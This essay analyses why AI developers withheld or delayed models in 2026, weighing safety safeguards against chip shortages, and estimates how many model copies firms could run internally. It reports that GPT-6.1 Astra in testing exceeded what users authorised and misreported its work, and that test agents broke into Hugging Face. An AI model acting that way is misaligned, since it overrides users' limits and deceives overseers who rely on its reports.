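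The later Fable and Mythos models follow the same pattern. The public can use Fable 5.1, while Mythos 5.1 went to a small set of vetted organisations. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Mythos 5.1 scored 61.7 per cent on a test of hacking scenarios and 79.1 per cent on a protein-design test. Fable's safeguards interfere with both kinds of work but have little effect on most other uses. On a set of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6 per cent and Mythos 5.2, which is again the same underlying model, scored 75.3 per cent.

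A shortage of chips can't explain this split, because producing a token takes about as much computing with Fable as with Mythos. Anthropic also charged the same for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so it did not earn a higher price from the restricted version. Concern about misuse is the best explanation for withholding these abilities, and classifying the model as "released" or "unreleased" would miss that they remain withheld.

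By November, Anthropic had begun letting security teams and life scientists apply for access to the restricted abilities. A hospital's security staff might therefore get an ability that its other employees cannot buy. Vetting applicants takes time, so a shortage of staff to do it may now limit access more than a shortage of chips does.

Governments can also decide who gets a model. After the June launch, Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to a later notice, export controls on Mythos 5 had been lifted and some American organisations had regained access with the US government's approval. Anthropic has since restored both models. While the controls applied, more chips or better classifiers would not have been enough to restore Mythos 5 to the affected organisations.

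### GPT-6 Astra and its successors

Within about four months, OpenAI delayed its first Astra model, cancelled the second and released the third.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that its Astra model might have reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety rules. A model at this level can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests this might be the first public case of a leading developer slowing work on a model specifically over cyber risk.

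OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release over several weeks while it strengthened its protections. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a test that tried to trick models into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI at first limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers.

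OpenAI also released Astra in stages, starting on 3 September. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in OpenAI's Daybreak programme got it first and that other paying customers would get it "in the coming days". Newsbricks reports that many subscribers complained about the wait and Altman thanked them for their patience without giving a date. About a week after the launch, ordinary subscribers had Astra and OpenAI was turning away new Pro customers.

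Safeguards best explain the delay of several weeks before launch. OpenAI described the safeguards it was adding and also paused its own use of the model, which a shortage of chips for customers would not easily explain. The wait of a few days after launch is harder to explain, because starting with a small group lets a company both watch for misuse and avoid overloading its servers. After that, computing capacity limited how many people could get the largest allowance. If OpenAI had finished the safeguards in early August, customers would probably have had Astra sooner, though with tighter limits.

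Its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due for release in October, but OpenAI announced on 28 September that it would not release the model. In the company's tests, the model had sometimes gone beyond what users had authorised and given inaccurate accounts of its work. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that it "didn’t quite meet the bar". Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* explains that OpenAI had made the model less likely to give up on hard tasks, and had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

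A shortage of chips is a plausible alternative explanation for the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had stopped selling new Pro plans less than three weeks earlier, and another flagship would have brought in more heavy users. In the week of the cancellation, it released GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper model that is easier to provide to many users. A new safety failure would also have damaged OpenAI's reputation at a time when officials and investors were watching the company closely.

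OpenAI had little reason to invent a safety problem to hide a computing shortage. It had just publicly admitted a shortage for Astra, and it could have limited GPT-6.1 Astra to expensive plans. Instead it described embarrassing faults in the model. It did so one day before its annual developer conference, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. Jain also said that OpenAI has an especially high bar for models it ships to users. If that bar is higher than the one for internal use, OpenAI's staff will sometimes have a model that customers can't get, even when there are plenty of chips.

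OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for a new flagship than they would have under the planned October release. The new model was much cheaper per task than the first Astra, so, as with Fable 5, the eventual release fits either explanation. InfoCity reports that GPT-6.2 Astra was still at the Critical level for cybersecurity and was OpenAI's first public model rated "High" for its ability to speed up AI development, so the release did not depend on the model being less capable. OpenAI instead expanded its monitoring and tightened its filters.

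### Staff who doubt that the next models can be released

A week later, *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be released safely. Mills had spoken to more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. They said the unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones, and researchers have not found a technical way to control the most advanced systems. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

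An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that it might slow down or hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed early training of a recent model to improve security. Anthropic also objected that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Two dozen sources are a lot for a report of this kind, and the replies make it more credible. But the people who talk to a journalist are often the most worried, and Mills doesn't say what share of employees agree with them. Neither company had announced that it would stop releasing its best models. The sources feared executives would put profit before safety, which would mean releasing the models too early.

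If the staff are right, the companies are holding these models back because they doubt they can control them, and doubling the world's supply of chips would not remove that doubt. The delay would also have no obvious end, because nobody can schedule the solution to a research problem the way a builder can schedule a data centre.

### Keeping the best model for a company's own products

Big Technology's *When Artificial Intelligence Is Too Valuable To Sell* argued in July 2026 that a developer might also withhold a model because it can earn more by using it than by selling it. A company that is far ahead can charge high prices for access to its model, but when several companies are level, competition lowers that price and the profit goes to whoever builds the best products on top of the models. A company with a narrow lead might therefore do best by keeping its newest model to itself and building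 products that competitors can't match with older technology.

Suppose a developer makes $500 million a month in profit from selling access and would lose half of that if it withheld its best model. If competitors catch up in four months, withholding costs it $1 billion. To break even, the products it builds in that time would need to earn $1 billion more than they would have without the exclusive model, though those extra earnings could be spread over years if customers stayed. A shortage of chips makes withholding more attractive, because a chip running another company's coding tool can't run the developer's own at the same time.

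Big Technology considers the scenario unlikely, since withholding models would probably destroy the laboratories' revenue from selling access just as they were preparing to sell shares. Altman rejected it in an interview that week, saying "I want to put that in everyone's hands" and calling the concentration of power with AI terrifying. Any chief executive whose customers feared losing access would say this, but OpenAI has so far acted consistently with it, selling both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra through its API, where competitors can build on them.

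Commercial and safety motives can lead to the same decision. For instance, Fable 5's classifiers block suspected distillation. Anthropic's reason is that copied models could spread without safeguards, but the block also protects its business. Mills describes a proposal to keep the strongest models inside the companies and let outsiders use them only through products for science, mathematics or office work. Staff who fear the models might support it for safety reasons, and it would also give the companies the exclusive products that Big Technology describes.

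The best way to tell the motives apart is to look at how a company uses a withheld model internally. If it worries about control, it should restrict use by its own staff and in its own products too, whereas a company with a purely commercial motive would use the model as widely as possible internally. OpenAI's pauses of internal work on Astra in August fit the safety motive. They also risked putting OpenAI behind Anthropic, which was insisting at the time that it did not need to slow down, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. Too little is public about internal use of the models still unreleased in November to make the same comparison.

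| Case | Developer's stated reason | Other plausible reason | What would tell them apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's better models, August 2025 | Too few chips to offer them | The models were not ready | Whether OpenAI released them as its computing grew |
| Claude's usage limits, spring 2026 | Demand beyond capacity | Anthropic kept chips for training | How Anthropic divided its chips between training and customers |
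| Mythos Preview, April to June 2026 | Risk of cyberattacks | Too few chips, high cost per token | When the safeguards passed their tests and when enough chips arrived |
| Fable 5's limited time in subscriptions, June 2026 | Uncertain demand and limited capacity | Higher revenue from charging by the token | Whether subscribers got it back as soon as capacity allowed |
| Restricted abilities of Mythos 5 and later versions | Misuse in cybersecurity and biology | Control over who can compete | Whether Anthropic turns away qualified applicants who are also competitors |
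| GPT-6 Astra, August to September 2026 | Stronger safeguards needed | Time to add capacity | Whether OpenAI launched it as soon as the safeguards were ready |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Failure to meet safety standards | Cost of serving it, fear of bad publicity | Results for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same safety tests |
| Unreleased models, November 2026 | Safety work still unfinished | Advantage in research and products | Whether the companies restrict their own use as strictly |

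## Whether a capability must be widely deployed to be transformative

Developers' own staff could use some of the models withheld from the public in 2026. A capability counts as transformative here if it at least doubles some yearly rate for a large economy or a whole field, however few people use it. If a few thousand copies of a model inside one company could do that, a shortage of chips for customers would not delay the effect.

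### Results that people can reuse

How many copies of a model must run to produce a given effect depends mostly on whether people can reuse what each copy produces. Once a model has written a correct proof, every mathematician who reads it can use it. A model that answers patients' questions has to write a new answer for each patient, so serving twice as many patients takes about twice as much chip time.

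Most work in an economy resembles answering patients. Epoch AI's *Consequences of automating remote work* estimates that automating all the work people can do remotely would double the economy in the most conservative scenario and multiply it more than tenfold in an optimistic one. Even much smaller effects would require millions of copies of an AI. Suppose a country has 150 million workers and its output per hour normally grows 2 per cent a year. To double that rate, AI would have to add the work of about three million people in the first year, and at least as much again in every later year.

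Finding flaws in software takes far fewer copies of a model, because one repair protects everyone who installs it. Anthropic first gave Claude Mythos Preview to only about fifty organisations, yet Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosures of software vulnerabilities after the model appeared. Attackers don't need many copies either. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR counted about 700 agents in the attack. However, polls by Epoch AI and Ipsos in June and September found no detectable increase in the share of American adults experiencing cyber incidents.

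A few copies of an AI system might also identify a promising drug target, but what matters is how many new drugs are approved each year, and approval requires trials in people. Hyperdimensional's *Where We Are Headed* adds that learning to mass-produce an invention and bring it to market takes more time and a lot of capital. It argues that AI will speed up this work but not automate it.

A small number of copies could matter most in AI research. A better training method improves every later model, and the developer can test it without waiting for trials or factories.

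### How many copies one developer can run

Training takes about six operations per weight for each token of text, two to make the prediction and four to work out how to adjust the weights. Running the model takes only the two for prediction. If a model uses N weights per token and trains on D tokens, the number of tokens that the same chips could process in the time training took is

$$\frac{6ND}{2N} = 3D$$

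If a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens in 90 days, the same chips could process 90 trillion tokens in the next 90 days, or 11.6 million per second, whatever the model's size. At 35 tokens per second each, that makes about 330,000 streams, where a stream is one copy writing without a pause.

This number is too high for real work, because chips are less efficient when serving than when training. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* assumes that serving achieves 5 to 30 per cent of the chips' stated speed, while the table assumes that training achieved 40 per cent. The table also assumes that each request has 25,000 input tokens, 80 per cent of them already stored, and 1,000 output tokens, so the chips process five new input tokens for every output token. Relating each token to the long text before it at least doubles the arithmetic.

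| Correction, applied in turn | Streams at 5 per cent efficiency | Streams at 30 per cent efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Lower efficiency when serving | 41,000 | 250,000 |
| Five new input tokens per output token | 6,900 | 41,000 |
| Attention to a long history | 3,400 | 21,000 |

The last correction may count some computation twice, since the efficiency figures probably include some of what attention requires. But real agents can have even longer histories. Peter Steinberger, an OpenAI engineer, ran 100 coding agents for 30 days, and they used 603 billion tokens in 7.6 million requests, according to daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens*. That is about 79,000 tokens per request. Each agent averaged about 2,300 tokens a second, far more than it could have written, so most of the tokens must have been text it was reading or rereading.

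A large developer also has far more chips than one training run needs. Epoch AI estimates that in autumn 2025 OpenAI's models generated about 19 trillion tokens a day, or 220 million per second, equivalent to 6.3 million streams. OpenAI used about 44 per cent of its computing to generate these tokens.

The larger forecasts look less extravagant when compared with the capacity of all a company's chips. *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that *Counting AGIs* quotes, describes millions of copies of a model working at 10 to 100 times human speed on the chips that trained it, based on the cluster sizes he expected by about 2027. People think at around 380 words a minute, so two million copies at ten times that speed would produce about 170 million tokens per second. That is 15 times what the training cluster in the example could process, but less than OpenAI's output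 in autumn 2025.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* predicts that by the end of 2027 a leading company will use 6 per cent of its computing power to run a million copies of an AI model at 50 times human thinking speed. Together, the copies would write about 670 million tokens per second. At OpenAI's 2025 efficiency, 6 per cent of its computing power would have produced 30 million tokens per second, so matching the forecast would require a 22-fold increase. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. Another two and a quarter years of growth at that rate would be enough, provided the new model needed no more computing per token than GPT-5.

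Epoch AI's worldwide estimate of 500 million to 20 billion output tokens per second equals about 14 million streams for long agent sessions or 570 million for short requests. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* more recently estimated that the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once with the best models, or billions with efficient open models.

### Why a stream is not a worker

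A stream writes about three million tokens a day. Epoch AI tried two ways of converting such numbers into human work. The first assumes that a person thinks at 380 words a minute for eight hours a day, or about 240,000 tokens, which would make one stream equivalent to twelve or thirteen people. The second uses METR's programming tasks, on which GPT-5 used 100,000 to a million tokens to do what took a person an hour. By that measure, a stream does between 0.4 and 3.8 days of human work each day.

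Epoch AI combined the two methods and estimated that OpenAI could have deployed about 7 million "digital workers" in October 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do. Epoch AI stresses that people can do many other tasks that AI can't, regardless of how much computing it uses.

A single stream is less practical for longer jobs. AISI found that an agent needs billions of tokens for a week's work, and at 35 tokens per second one stream would take 11 months to write a billion. The true time would be shorter, since many of the tokens an agent uses are probably text it rereads. But a developer can't simply divide the job among a thousand streams when each step depends on the last.

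Agents also need supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. A company running 20,000 agents at once might therefore run out of people to supervise them before it ran out of chips.

Even without that limit, the copies would have to divide their work and combine the results, because twenty thousand copies that all tried the same idea would produce one result. In a July 2026 report listed on the same Epoch AI page, Phil Trammell argues that the difficulty of dividing, coordinating and recombining work might hold up even millions of automated researchers.

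### How developers divide their computing

Developers can divide their chips between customers and research, but a chip used for one is unavailable for the other. Anthropic's IPO filing gives the best recent figures, which Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* uses to estimate the split. Epoch AI's *Company spending breakdown* gives an earlier estimate based on press reports.

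| Developer and period | Serving customers | Training, research and internal use |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, autumn 2025 | About 44% | About 56% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2025 | At most 44% | At least 52% |
| Anthropic, all of 2025 | About 40% | About 60% |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | At most 27% | At least 66% |

OpenAI's figures are shares of chips and Anthropic's are shares of spending, so the two sets are only roughly comparable. Free access to Claude accounts for up to 7 per cent of Anthropic's spending in the first half of 2026, so that row does not add up to 100.

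Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving paying customers in those six months, and at least $5.9 billion on training, research and internal use. It told investors that it had "consistently operated in a compute-constrained environment where customer demand exceeds available compute". If it had moved a quarter of that other computing to its customers, it could have given them about 60 per cent more. The shortage that customers noticed therefore resulted partly from how Anthropic chose to divide its computing. That choice may have been sensible for Anthropic, since a company that stopped training new models would soon lose customers.

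Total supply is growing quickly too. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the first half of the year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. But new chips need not go to customers. When OpenAI restricted research on Astra in August for security reasons, the computing used for training experiments with Astra-class models fell by 59 per cent in a week. Researchers used most of the freed chips for experiments on other models, offsetting about 85 per cent of the drop.

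Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes that developers also sell their models through cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, and may be unable to reassign the chips used for those sales to research. A developer could therefore probably run fewer copies for its own purposes than its total computing implies.

### Why developers would use a very capable model first

The first argument for internal use is that it costs little relative to a developer's total spending on computing. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of agent computing a day at API prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. If all of them used $600 a day, the list price would be about $1.2 billion a year. Anthropic spends roughly 15 cents on serving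 for each dollar of revenue, so the actual cost would be nearer $170 million, or less than half a per cent of its current spending on computing. At $7,000 a day each, the share would be about 5 per cent.

If a model cost ten times as much to run, Anthropic could afford to give its own staff access long before it could offer the model to millions of subscribers, because the limit on serving capacity hardly applies to staff use.

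Employees also need fewer safeguards. In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) point out that companies often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request. Employees can let a model read private code, start training runs and call on other AI systems, which outside customers would not be allowed to do. They conclude that companies have strong incentives to keep their most capable systems for work that is too valuable or too risky to open to outsiders. They also think internal use influences which models the public gets later and when.

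According to OpenAI's figures, the median researcher's spending on agents at OpenAI stayed at around $150 a day into July and then climbed to about $600 by late August. Willison guesses that the rise began when staff got the model that OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If he is right, they had it about five weeks before the first customers did. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and researchers may have had other reasons to spend more.

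In a more ambitious version of the argument, a laboratory uses its own AI to build better AI, and needs no customers to do so. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* describes the sequence that many people in San Francisco expect. A laboratory builds an AI as good as its best researchers, runs millions of copies, uses their discoveries to train a better AI researcher, and repeats the process until it has systems much smarter than people.

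So few people now do this research that the sequence is worth taking seriously. Epoch AI puts the staff of the leading laboratories at around 10,000, not all of them researchers. Even 3,400 streams, the lowest figure in the table of corrections, would be a large addition if each one did the work of a person. OpenAI's research organisation already uses 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, but that ratio counts the hours agents run and is weak evidence of how much they achieve. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled is closer to what the definition of transformative requires, but it covers only one company.

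### Whether wide use would come first anyway

*Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* summarises and replies to Epoch AI's opposing argument, that most of the growth would come from wide use of AI. Epoch AI argues that research outside AI often needs physical work in laboratories, which will be slow to automate. AI research doesn't, but it needs long-term planning, skilled computer use and good judgement about which ideas to try. By the time AI has these skills, it will be able to do many other remote jobs, so it will already have spread through the economy. A shortage of chips to serve customers would then delay the growth.

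OpenAI has observed that high-level planning remains a tiny fraction of what its researchers ask agents to do, and that people still choose the research priorities. In October 2026, Epoch AI said that AI could not yet automate AI research.

But the argument applies to complete automation, and AI can speed up research well before it can do all of it. OpenAI says that use of agents has grown faster among its researchers than on its other teams. These researchers understand the tools better than almost anyone, can change them when they fail, and don't need a contract or security review to try a new version. AI research might therefore benefit from a new model sooner than most fields, even if it takes longer than most to automate fully.

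A laboratory can have enough chips to run many agents but too few to test their ideas, because testing a new training method means training models. OpenAI expects computing to become more of a bottleneck as agents remove other bottlenecks. If a laboratory doubled the number of its agents without adding chips, each agent would have less than half as much computing for experiments, because running the added agents would also use some.

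Sceptics about rapid change also allow for this case. AI as Normal Technology's *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) argues that AI will affect society roughly as earlier technologies did, unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself.

### Whether firms adopt AI more slowly than chips arrive

Chip supply may not be the main limit on effects that do need wide use. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) reports that the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months, based on the same Census Bureau question. That is growth of about 35 per cent a year, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

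Firms can also use AI without gaining from it. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40 per cent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on earnings stayed at 37 per cent. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan summarised in September 2026, found a similar gap in programming. AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, and downloads did not rise to match. Some step between writing code and releasing a product, perhaps testing or review, evidently sped up much less. More chips would have produced more code without speeding up that step.

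Capability overhang is also common among workers. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) describes an OpenAI study of the jobs most vulnerable to automation, such as bookkeeping. People in those jobs use AI for three times as many of their relevant tasks as people in less exposed jobs, but still for a fraction of what it could do in theory. OpenAI has a commercial interest in greater use, but the independent figures support the same conclusion.

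The number of firms using AI is a poor guide to demand for chips, however, because existing customers can use far more. Anthropic's revenue retention was about 900 per cent in September 2026, meaning that the same customers were paying roughly nine times as much as a year before. The number of customers bringing in at least $100,000 a year rose from just over 950 to more than 11,900. Demand for chips can therefore grow faster than supply even while the share of firms using AI rises slowly.

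Even this growth appears to be slowing. Anthropic's revenue rose about 2.5-fold from the first quarter of 2026 to the second, then by 47 per cent to $17 billion in the third. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* raises the question of whether demand is approaching saturation. A shortage of computing could explain the slowdown just as well. Growth of 47 per cent a quarter is about 4.6-fold a year, close to the fourfold yearly growth in Anthropic's spending on computing. If a company sold all the capacity it set aside for customers, its revenue would grow about as fast as its spending on computing, unless it changed its prices, its efficiency or the share of capacity it gave customers.

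### What adoption so far says about models still to come

All of these figures describe models that firms could already buy, mostly in 2025 and 2026. Some of the same obstacles would delay the use of a stronger model, and its greater skill at mathematics would not shorten the delay. A hospital would still need to check the model, a bank would still need to connect it to old software, and a regulator might still need to approve what it did.

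Other obstacles exist because present models are unreliable. If programmers release only a little more software because they have to check everything an agent writes, a model that made far fewer mistakes might raise releases much more than earlier models did. Similarly, the experience of firms that have tried agents and seen no effect on earnings is good evidence that today's agents are hard to use profitably, but weak evidence about an agent that could take over a whole job with little supervision.

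Adoption can also be quick where users are willing. The Next Web's *OpenAI says nearly all its employees have switched from chatbots to Codex* reports that 98 per cent of OpenAI's staff used its coding agent in 2026, up from about 40 per cent in August 2025. All the figures come from OpenAI, and its staff are not typical users, because they get the agent free and helped to build it. The people most likely to use an unreleased model for AI research already work under these conditions, which a bank can't copy. The slow spread of AI among ordinary firms is therefore a poor guide to how soon such a model would have an effect inside the company that made it.
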